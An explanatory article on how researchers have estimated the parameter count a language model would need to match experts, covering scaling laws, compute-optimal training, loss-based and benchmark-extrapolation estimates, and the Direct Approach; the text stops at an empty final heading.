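# How many parameters would a language model need to match experts on most language tasks?

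## What an estimate of the required size is made of

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Since then, researchers and commentators have tried to estimate how many a model would need to match experts on most language tasks, from answering exam questions to translating and summarising. Their estimates range from under a trillion (10^12) to 10^35, which comes from an extrapolation for competition mathematics. Many rough guesses fall between one and ten trillion.

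Estimates of the required size differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), probably in large part because people are estimating different quantities. Nobody can measure the required size directly, so an estimator takes scores from existing models, extends them along some curve and converts the end point into a parameter count. Reasonable people disagree about how to do each of these steps.

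### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

GPT-3 is a good example because its developers published the relevant figures. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3 proper. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden estimates roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

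During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 14%.

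Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts the total at about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

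GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them on each token. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, likened such a system to several smaller specialised models stitched together, with each query going to the most suitable one. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count can be many times its active count, and only the active parameters enter the formula for compute. The distinction matters for guesses stated in trillions, because mixture-of-experts models passed one trillion parameters early. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's Switch Transformer at 1.7 trillion parameters and its GLaM at 1.2 trillion, when the largest dense models had a little over 500 billion. The guesses that followed GPT-3 extrapolated from a dense model, so the total count of a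 mixture-of-experts model is a poor test of them.

### The four steps

Nearly every estimate follows the same procedure.

1. Choose a set of tasks and the score that counts as success.
2. Find how scores on those tasks vary with model size, or with loss, among existing models.
3. Extend that relation until it reaches the target score.
4. Convert the point reached into a number of parameters.

The target in step one, "human level", can mean the score of an ordinary person, the score of a qualified one, or the highest possible score. These differ widely on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues give 25% for random guessing, 34.5% for the average human rater and 89.8% for the average expert. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, which is above the average rater but 46 points below the average expert. The same data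 can therefore suggest that reaching "human level" on this test takes a model smaller than GPT-3 or a much larger one, depending on the baseline.

The maximum score is 100% in principle, but somewhat lower on a test with ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key. Finnveden measured progress against this maximum rather than against human performance, rescaling each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the maximum as 1. On that scale, experts score 0.86 on MMLU and GPT-3 scores 0.25.

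The estimate also depends on what "most" means, because a model can have a high average while doing poorly on many tasks, and the reverse can happen too. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 67.6% on MMLU. It scored 92% on US foreign policy and 91% on sociology, but only 32% on high-school mathematics and 31% on abstract algebra, not far above chance. If the bar in every subject is the experts' average of 89.8% (a simplification, since experts' scores also vary by subject), Chinchilla cleared it in four of the 57 subjects. A model that matches experts on most tasks needs to clear it in at least 29. A model could in principle reach the experts' average by excelling in a few subjects and falling slightly short in all the others, though in practice the two criteria tend to move together. Finnveden leaned towards breadth because models often beat single benchmarks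 by picking up statistical quirks in the data, and would be much more impressed by one model that reached human performance on almost all the tests from at most 100 examples of each.

Step two usually uses loss as an intermediate measure, partly because loss behaves regularly (Brown and colleagues noted that it correlates well with performance on many practical tasks) and partly because size alone can mislead. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more text than the small ones could use efficiently under the scaling laws of the time. A plot of their scores against size therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of giving smaller models more data relative to their size. Finnveden avoided this problem by relating scores to loss, then using the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate what it would take to lower the loss further.

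Some more recent work skips the intermediate stage. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) relates benchmark accuracy directly to training compute. This removes one source of error, but the last step, converting compute into parameters, still requires a rule.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

On a plot of test score against the logarithm of model size, where each unit to the right is a tenfold increase in size, the points tend to lie flat at first, then climb, then level off. This is partly just because a score cannot go far below what guessing would get or above the maximum, so a curve that rises from one to the other has to flatten at both ends.

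*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the steps between a model's loss and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A question is marked right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the other options, so a gradual rise in that probability produces a sudden change from wrong to right. This change happens at different model sizes for different questions, because some are harder than others. If most questions are of medium difficulty, total accuracy rises fastest in the middle of the size range and more slowly at either end, where only the few easy or very hard questions change.

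Scores rise more steeply on tasks with several parts. Lohn gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets 3% of five-digit answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33% right, and at 95% it gets 77%. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the model had suddenly learned to multiply.

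The usual form for such a curve is the sigmoid, or logistic function. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer the largest body of evidence for it in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted sigmoids to the near-best score at each level of training compute, aiming for a curve with 98% of models on or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period also fit the next well, with the share of later models on or below the curve staying within two percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve. To avoid extrapolating, they compared periods only within the range of compute that both covered. Their result is therefore good evidence that a sigmoid describes existing models, but much weaker evidence that a sigmoid fitted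 to the lower half of the data can predict the top of the curve.

An estimate of the required size depends on the curve used to extrapolate scores to larger models. Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters scores 50% on a test where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, and scores are rising by 10 points for every tenfold increase in size. A straight line reaches 90% after four more tenfold increases, at 10^15 parameters. A sigmoid with the same slope at the same point needs about 5.5, which is about 3 × 10^16 parameters. For a target of 99%, the line needs 4.9 tenfold increases and the sigmoid 11.5, so the two estimates differ by a factor of several million even though they start from the same data.

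The sigmoid can also give the smaller number. If the model had been at 30% with the same slope, the sigmoid would still be accelerating and would reach 70% slightly before the line. Which shape gives the larger number depends on where the sigmoid bends, and that is hard to estimate from noisy scores on the lower part of the curve. Finnveden therefore fitted both shapes, and expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the sigmoids to be, if anything, too pessimistic, but called this speculation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that Finnveden and another forecaster, Owen, both tried linear and sigmoidal forms.

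### The general loss formula

For estimates that go through loss, step four needs a formula connecting loss to parameters. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who were working at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to over 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, ten times the parameters reduces A/N^α only by a factor of 2.2, and ten times the data reduces B/D^β only by a factor of 1.9.

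Putting three models into the formula shows what it implies. Gopher was DeepMind's large model before Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

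The GPT-3 row is only illustrative, since OpenAI used different text and a different tokenizer. In that row, the data term accounts for four-fifths of the avoidable loss, which suggests that GPT-3 was limited far more by too little training text than by too few parameters.

### Two rules for spending compute

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, one would train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. They based this on simpler power laws, one for each ingredient. When data are plentiful, for instance, loss falls as (8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. This form has no floor E, though they acknowledged that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. When extended to around a trillion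 parameters, the laws also begin to conflict with each other, which the next section discusses.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to two features of the earlier experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps) for all their runs, and the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. This made training on less data look worse than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. Many of the earlier models also had under 100 million parameters, and the best size does not follow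 a perfectly straight trend from there upwards.

Chinchilla was trained to test the new rule, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its data and about the same compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other evaluation. The comparison is convincing, although it covers only one pair of large models.

The choice of rule greatly changes the size estimate. If a target score requires a thousand times the compute of some starting model, the model would need to be about 155 times larger under the 2020 rule but only about 32 times larger under the 2022 rule. A model of a given size, however, costs more under the later rule. Lohn put the price of a trillion-parameter model at about $25 million under the earlier trend and about $650 million under the later one, and noted that the more expensive model would be much more capable.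 Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ greatly in capability.

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters make 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio has become the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, the split that gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget. It leads to a very simple conversion. Put D = 20N into C = 6ND and the result is C = 120N², so that

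N = √(C/120)

Training a model with a trillion parameters would then take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and training one with ten trillion would take a hundred times as much. The compute used to train GPT-3 would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's actual size.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the formula suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an empirical calibration that doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted constants, and the tables in Hoffmann and colleagues support this. For a model of one trillion parameters, their first method gave 21 trillion tokens, their second 26.5 trillion, and their third, which uses the loss formula itself, 94 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays constant as compute grows only if α and β are equal. With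 values of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio rises slowly, and the increase adds up over many orders of magnitude. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups also found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, but that one of them found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality text.

The answer also depends on whether "required" means the compute-optimal size or the smallest size that can reach the target loss. The compute-optimal model reaches that loss with the least training compute. A smaller model can reach it with more data, as long as its size penalty alone is less than the gap between the target and E. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty, so the optimal model is larger than the smallest possible one by a factor of (1 + α/β)^(1/α), or about ten, whatever the target. Even once the tasks, score and loss are settled, the required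 number of parameters can therefore vary by about a factor of ten. Developers have a reason to go below the optimum, since smaller models cost less to run. Many do, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for that purpose.

### Who proposed trillions

The guess of one to ten trillion parameters seems to have no single original source. The explicit statements are informal and date from the first reactions to GPT-3. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern judged from "eyeballing the graphs" that models would solve many benchmarks by ten trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The essay also quotes a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398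 trillion parameters, which is 2^42.

Barba gave a slightly higher figure in *Are We a $1B Investment Away from General AI?*, a trade-press article written when GPT-3 was open only to selected developers. Barba extended the trend lines in OpenAI's paper and found that they reached human-level accuracy at 15 to 20 trillion parameters, about a hundred times the size of GPT-3. Barba cautioned that small errors could shift the result by an order of magnitude, that the trend might not hold, and that there might not be enough text.

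Both guesses use the tests in the GPT-3 paper as their target. Many of those tests measure reading comprehension or common sense that ordinary people have, so neither guess is strictly an estimate for experts. Barba's third caveat turned out to be the serious one. Both writers extended graphs of eight models that had all been trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the 2022 formula, a model trained on that much text cannot get its loss below about 1.94, however many parameters it has. Chinchilla reached about that loss with 70 billion parameters.

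## Estimates from text prediction alone

Because loss is so predictable, several people have tried to estimate the required size from it alone, without test scores. Choosing a target loss is difficult because nobody knows what loss corresponds to expert performance. One attempt used the point where the 2020 scaling laws contradict each other, another used half of GPT-3's loss, and a third used the loss at which a judge can hardly tell a model's text from a person's.

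### The crossing point at a trillion parameters

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws could not both hold for very large models. The first gives the loss of a model that makes the best use of its training compute. Here compute C is in petaflop-days (PF-days), and one PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The second gives the lowest loss that a large model can reach from D tokens of text:

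L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

The second law should set a floor under the loss predicted by the first, because a compute-efficient model cannot do better than the best result possible with the text it reads. Under the 2020 rule, the amount of text grows very slowly with compute, so this floor falls roughly as C^-0.03, while the first law has loss falling as C^-0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by 11% but the floor by only about 7%. Since the predicted loss falls faster, it must eventually reach the floor. Beyond that point, the first law predicts a loss below the floor, which is impossible.

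The paper also describes the problem in terms of overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that data should grow as C^0.54 to limit overfitting, but in compute-efficient training that reads each token once, it grows only as C^0.26. A large enough model would therefore overfit even if it never saw the same text twice.

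"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its two equations for loss cross at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It describes these values as highly uncertain and says they could move by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. Solving the equations with the paper's rounded constants gives about 10^5 PF-days, 6 trillion parameters and a loss nearer 1.5.

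Kaplan and colleagues thought the most obvious interpretation was that their laws fail at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that if a model cannot usefully grow past a trillion parameters unless its data requirements change in kind, a model of that size may have already extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss of 1.7 would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, which E represents in the 2022 formula. Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, would reach their best performance at about a trillion parameters.

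Of the 2020 estimates, this one comes closest to deriving a trillion parameters from measurements. But it is an estimate of where prediction stops improving, and is not based on any comparison with people. A model with the lowest possible loss could be well above experts on some tasks and below them on others.

The crossing also turned out to be close. In 2020, when their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. Training GPT-3 later that year took about 3,640 PF-days, more than a third of the compute at the crossing.

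Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, revisited the contradiction with models that generate very small images and found the same kind of crossing. They suggested that it comes from how efficiently models learn. A small model that reads its data once ends up well above the floor set by L(D), because one pass is not enough to learn everything it could from the data. Larger models learn more from the same data, so they get closer to the floor. Part of the improvement in L(C) therefore comes from learning more from each token, and that improvement runs out once there is little more to learn from each one. After that, the loss would have to follow the slower data law.

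Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis but said they were not certain how the contradiction resolves. They also showed how sensitive the projection is to the exponent for optimal model size, by shading the region covered when that exponent changes by 5% either way. A blog post on the paper, *the scaling inconsistency*, called the argument intuitive and said it meant that dataset size would soon replace model size as the main constraint on performance.

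Another result in the same paper is evidence against the idea of maximal performance. Henighan and colleagues trained image-prediction models further to classify images. Larger models kept making fewer classification errors, following a steady power law, even at sizes where prediction loss had nearly levelled off. If language behaves similarly, a model whose loss is near the entropy of text could still have a lot to gain on language tasks. The researchers also said that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of that entropy, which makes the figure of 1.7 hard to rely on.

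The 2022 laws removed most of the argument for a limit at a trillion parameters. If training data grow with compute as fast as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the floor set by the 2020 data law falls as C^-0.048. This is almost parallel to the compute trend of C^-0.050, so the crossing either disappears or moves very far away. The crossing is impossible under their own loss formula, because the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens is always A/N^α above the best loss possible with D tokens.

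The old balance between parameters and data was already wrong for models much smaller than those near the crossing, where Henighan and colleagues had expected the best balance to change. Chinchilla's training text also exceeded the amount at the supposed crossing. The 2022 formula predicts nothing special at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. The predicted loss there is 1.90, and training the same model on 21 trillion tokens would lower it to 1.80. The formula's floor of 1.69 is close to the 1.7 from the crossing, probably by coincidence, since the two papers used different text and a model approaches the 2022 floor only as parameters and data grow without limit.

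### Halving GPT-3's loss

Also in 2020, Gwern estimated what it would take for a successor to GPT-3 to predict web text as well as a person. The calculation used the trend from the GPT-3 paper, with C again in PF-days:

L = 2.57 × C^-0.048

GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 PF-days gives a loss of 1.73 nats. Gwern assumed that human loss was about half that, or 0.86 nats, and thought the true gap was probably larger. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss would take about 8 × 10^9 PF-days (7 × 10^29 FLOP), which is 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

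Gwern estimated that if the largest projects kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, as they had been doing, one would reach this scale around 2027, which Gwern considered a little unlikely. If costs fell only because of cheaper hardware and better algorithms, halving every 16 months, Gwern estimated that a project that would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would cost $1 billion in 2038.

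Gwern did not convert this compute estimate, 2.2 million times GPT-3's, into a parameter count. Under the 2020 rule for model size, that much more compute corresponds to a model about 43,000 times larger. Scaling up from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives 7.5 × 10^15, while applying the fitted law directly, N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73, gives 2.2 × 10^16. The results differ because GPT-3 had fewer parameters than the roughly 520 billion the law gives for its compute. Both are roughly 10^16, about a thousand times Gwern's other guess of ten trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 76 trillion parameters.

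Finnveden objected to several steps in Gwern's estimate. The assumed gap between GPT-3 and people came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Gwern assumed this gap would close as fast as GPT-3's loss was falling on general text, but loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster. Extrapolating the faster trend on tests of this kind would lower the requirement to around 10^27 FLOP, or about 190 trillion parameters under the 2020 rule.

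A second objection, which would raise the estimate, is that Gwern extended the compute law to about 800,000 times the compute at the crossing point without allowing for the change of trend expected there. With the amount of text that compute-efficient training would use at that scale, the 2020 data law gives a minimum loss of about 1.13 nats, so reaching 0.86 would take much more data. Under the 2022 formula, halving GPT-3's loss is impossible with any amount of data, because the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and a minimum of 1.69. Differences in text and tokenizers make these figures only roughly comparable, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of two.

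In *Neural Scaling Laws*, an undated slide deck from the same period of scaling research, Caballero and Neal estimated how far the trend could go this century, taking the data limit into account. They multiplied a trillion dollars by a guess of 10^24 FLOP per dollar to get a maximum of 10^36 FLOP, a result they called highly speculative. A compute-efficient model trained with that much, which they named "GPT-∞", would have fewer than 10^20 parameters and a loss above 0.84 nats per token.

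The parameter figure comes from the 2020 rule, by which a trillion times GPT-3's compute calls for a model about 600 million times larger. (The slide has 6 billion times, which appears to be a slip.) It is a guess at the largest affordable model, not at the size needed to match experts. Caballero and Neal remarked that 0.84 nats seemed to be in the range of Claude Shannon's estimate of the entropy of English. But by their own conversion of ten characters to three tokens, 0.84 nats is about 0.36 bits per character, while Shannon's 1951 experiments suggested roughly 0.6 to 1.3. If Shannon was right, even a perfect predictor couldn't achieve the loss predicted for this model, which suggests that the power law would have failed well before 10^20 parameters.

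### How well people predict text

Finnveden's remaining objection was that nobody had given a source for the human figure. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) looked for one in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. The usual figure was a human perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is the loss expressed as an effective number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study in which people rated how human a sentence looked, on a scale from 0 to 3, rather than predicting words. Its researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of a few small models and extrapolated it far to the ratings of human sentences. For LAMBADA, OpenAI had given a human perplexity of between 1 and 2 without citing a source.

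Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments on passages from a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people repeatedly guessed the next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. A model with only 125 million parameters was more accurate than every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%.

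Some of the gap may be due to the format. Tokens often split words in odd places, and the players had not studied these splits. When the researchers kept only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether the gap shrank because the odd tokens had held people back or because the filter had also removed rare names, which models know better than people do.

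Accuracy also counts only the top guess, whereas loss depends on the probabilities, and a person cannot write down 50,000 of them for each word. The second experiment therefore had 54 people compare two tokens at a time: the one that really came next and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They chose one of eleven levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%.

Each answer implies a ratio between the probabilities the player gives to the two tokens. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, dividing each by the true token's probability and adding the results gives the inverse of the true token's probability. The researchers estimated this sum from a sample of likely tokens, weighting each by how often GPT-2 small would produce it. They also adjusted the scoring so that players had no reason to guess which token a machine had written.

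People did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure too. The estimate is rough because it rests on 1,640 comparisons covering 120 passages. The method tends to make any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in the researchers' tests, but the gap between people and models was much larger. A more serious concern is that people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, and some players found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that they could not measure human perplexity precisely but had reasonable evidence that it is high.

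If "human level" means predicting text as well as a person, GPT-2 small already reaches it with about 10^8 parameters, roughly eight orders of magnitude fewer than the 10^16 derived from Gwern's calculation. But GPT-2 small does not match people on most language tasks, let alone experts.

Shlegeris and colleagues gave two reasons why skill at predicting text differs from competence. Writing a coherent sentence takes only one good continuation, whereas a low loss requires sensible probabilities for all the plausible ones, including differences of style that hardly matter to a reader. Knowing a huge number of names and facts also helps in predicting web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly notes that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than people can, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

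The models had also been trained on billions of tokens for exactly this task, while the players had at most a few hours of practice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well people could ever predict text, but much stronger evidence that their actual performance is a poor target for a model's loss. The forum post *where is human level on text prediction* argued before anyone ran the test that if GPT-3 were already superhuman at predicting internet text, then matching people at prediction could not be enough for human-level general intelligence.

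### Telling a model's text from a person's

The third approach uses text that people write rather than their predictions. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* at the research organisation Epoch, where it became known as the Direct Approach. They imagined a judge who reads some text and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. The more text the judge needs, the better the imitation. They argued that a model that can avoid detection for the length of a scientific paper must be roughly as competent as the people who write such papers.

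This length depends directly on the model's loss. Suppose the judge knows exactly how likely each token is under both the human distribution and the model's. Each token then shifts the odds slightly towards a human or the model as the writer. For text written by people, the average shift per token towards a human, measured in natural logarithms, equals the model's loss minus the entropy of the text. This difference is L − E in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

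A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of nine to one, or 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, which brings the average evidence down to 1.76 nats and the average length to 1.76/(L − E) tokens. For Chinchilla, L − E is the sum of the size and data penalties, about 0.25 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens on average to identify its text.

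Real judges are much slower. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that people update in the same direction as an ideal judge but by a smaller amount, and divided the evidence by a constant "slowdown". The length k then becomes

k = 1.76 × slowdown / (L − E)

With a slowdown of 50, Chinchilla's seven tokens turn into about 360, or a few paragraphs.

The estimate required values for the slowdown and for the length a model must sustain. Neither has been measured, so they averaged guesses from Epoch's staff. The guesses for the slowdown give a lognormal distribution with a median of about 53 and a middle 70% range of about 10 to 289. Those for the length give a lognormal distribution with a median of about 21,000 tokens and a middle 70% range of about 3,100 to 142,000. The target was "transformative" AI, which is more demanding than matching experts on most language tasks.

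The paper gives its results as a distribution over compute. The parameters follow from finding the cheapest combination of N and D that reaches the required loss under the 2022 formula. At a slowdown of 53, the results are:

| Length the model must sustain (tokens) | Loss above the floor (nats) | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 5 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^26 |
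| 10,000 | 0.0094 | 4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 21,000 (median guess) | 0.0045 | 4 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^18 | 10^35 |
| 100,000 | 0.00094 | 4 × 10^17 | 10^21 | 3 × 10^39 |

The median guesses therefore give about 4 × 10^15 parameters. With the same compute, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give about 3 × 10^16. The second figure is higher because the fitted formula's optimal ratio at this scale is more than a thousand tokens per parameter.

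The estimates in the table depend heavily on the length, because doubling it halves the permitted loss above the floor, which takes about 90 times the compute and nearly eight times the parameters. Doubling the slowdown has the opposite effect. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution for parameters runs from about 2 trillion to 7 × 10^18, which puts one to ten trillion at the bottom of the range. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the original distribution upwards because it gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI.

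They presented the result as an upper bound because being indistinguishable from a competent person is sufficient for competence but not necessary. They gave the example of Go, which a program can play extremely well in a style no human would use. They also considered a chess model whose play a grandmaster would need 250 moves to distinguish from another grandmaster's. Since most games end sooner, the model should play at about grandmaster level, and training it would take more compute than a strong chess program needs. Similarly, a language model could answer exam questions better than experts even if readers could tell its prose from an expert's within a paragraph. The estimate is therefore consistent with an expert-level model having far fewer than 10^15 parameters.

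The strength of the bound depends on the judge and the kind of text being predicted. Raising the slowdown lowers the estimate because it assumes a less attentive judge, who is easier to fool, but fooling that judge is weaker evidence of expertise. Such a judge might miss a wrong step in a proof and still take the text for an expert's. A model whose output is indistinguishable from ordinary web pages shows the competence of the people who write them. A bound for experts would have to use experts' writing, but the constants in the 2022 formula come from a general collection of text.

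The extrapolation is also extremely long. At the median guesses, the loss above the floor is about 55 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and the compute is nearly 200 billion times greater. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that the scaling law might not hold that far and that their method had not yet been tested empirically. They suggested measuring the slowdown by having volunteers read text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure of its source. They also suggested that researchers could apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute needed is known.

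Training data would probably run out first. The median case requires about 5 × 10^18 tokens. Caballero and Neal guessed that people could collect between 10^15 and 10^16 bytes of text of similar quality to ordinary web pages this century, which is at most 2.5 × 10^15 tokens at four bytes per token. The model would need about 2,000 times as much text as the upper end of that guess.

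## Extending GPT-3's benchmark scores

Estimates based on loss alone don't show how well the resulting model would do on actual tests. In 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the test scores of the eight GPT-3 models to estimate how far scores would rise in larger models. He added newer models in 2022 and 2023, and the series is the closest thing to a derivation of the guess of one to ten trillion parameters.

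His 2020 curves pointed to a much larger number, about 66 trillion parameters for an average score of 90%. The later figure of a few trillion comes almost entirely from replacing the 2020 scaling laws with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, rather than from new test results.

### Turning scores into curves

Finnveden used eleven categories of test from the GPT-3 paper: translation, question answering, common sense, reading comprehension, completing passages, resolving pronouns, arithmetic, unscrambling words, analogies from the SAT (a US college entrance exam), the SuperGLUE suite of language-understanding tests, and ANLI, in which the model judges whether a statement is consistent with a description. He took the few-shot scores, meaning the model saw some solved examples in its prompt but got no further training on the task.

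A 1 on Finnveden's scale is the highest achievable score on a test, but nobody knows what that score is for most of these tests. Where a human score existed, he put the maximum about 5% above it. For translation he found no good data and guessed a maximum of 55 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

This rule places ordinary human performance at roughly 0.9. If people score 90% on a four-option test and the 5% means percentage points, the maximum is 95%. Guessing gives 25%, so the human score becomes (90 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.93. The same human score on a two-option test becomes 0.89. An average of 90% on Finnveden's scale is therefore close to the human baseline for many of the tests, though most of them require ordinary reading and common sense rather than expertise.

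All eight models were trained on the same amount of text, which distorts a plot of scores against model size. Scores appear to rise too slowly towards the largest model, so a line through the points would understate the gains that further growth could bring. Plotting scores against loss avoids this distortion. Finnveden used the logarithm of the loss because, under the 2020 laws, it falls linearly as the logarithms of parameters, tokens and compute rise. He could then relabel the same axis with any of these quantities.

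Weighting also affected the shape of the curve. OpenAI averaged over individual tests, and arithmetic has ten, compared with about four and a half in a typical category. Arithmetic scores rose sharply in the largest models, so OpenAI's average seemed to accelerate at the end. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared. He thought this was better but far from ideal, because it gave the eight SuperGLUE tests together the same weight as one unusual test of analogies.

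Most categories improved at similar rates and looked fairly straight on the plot. Finnveden attributed this partly to selection, because researchers pick tests of suitable difficulty for current models. Three categories behaved differently:

- In arithmetic and unscrambling, small models made no progress at all and larger ones improved very fast. Finnveden took these to be narrow tasks that a model gets right systematically once it has found the trick.
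- On ANLI, only the full-size GPT-3 had begun to improve. The makers of ANLI wrote it in three rounds. In each round they trained a model on the earlier questions and then asked people to write new ones that fooled it.

A commenter on the post explained the arithmetic and unscrambling results differently. GPT-3 receives numbers and words in irregular chunks, so it must learn which digits or letters each chunk contains before it can add or rearrange them. The commenter predicted that much smaller models would match GPT-3 if they received one digit or letter at a time. If so, the model size these tasks seem to require depends partly on the input format.

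Finnveden then extended each category's scores with a straight line and with a sigmoid. He left arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI out of the lines, and only ANLI out of the sigmoids. His sigmoids all run from 0 to 1 with an inflection point at 0.5, so he only had to fit each curve's horizontal position and steepness. He preferred sigmoids to lines as a median guess, though he thought the trend might stay linear until 80 or 90%.

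### From loss to parameters

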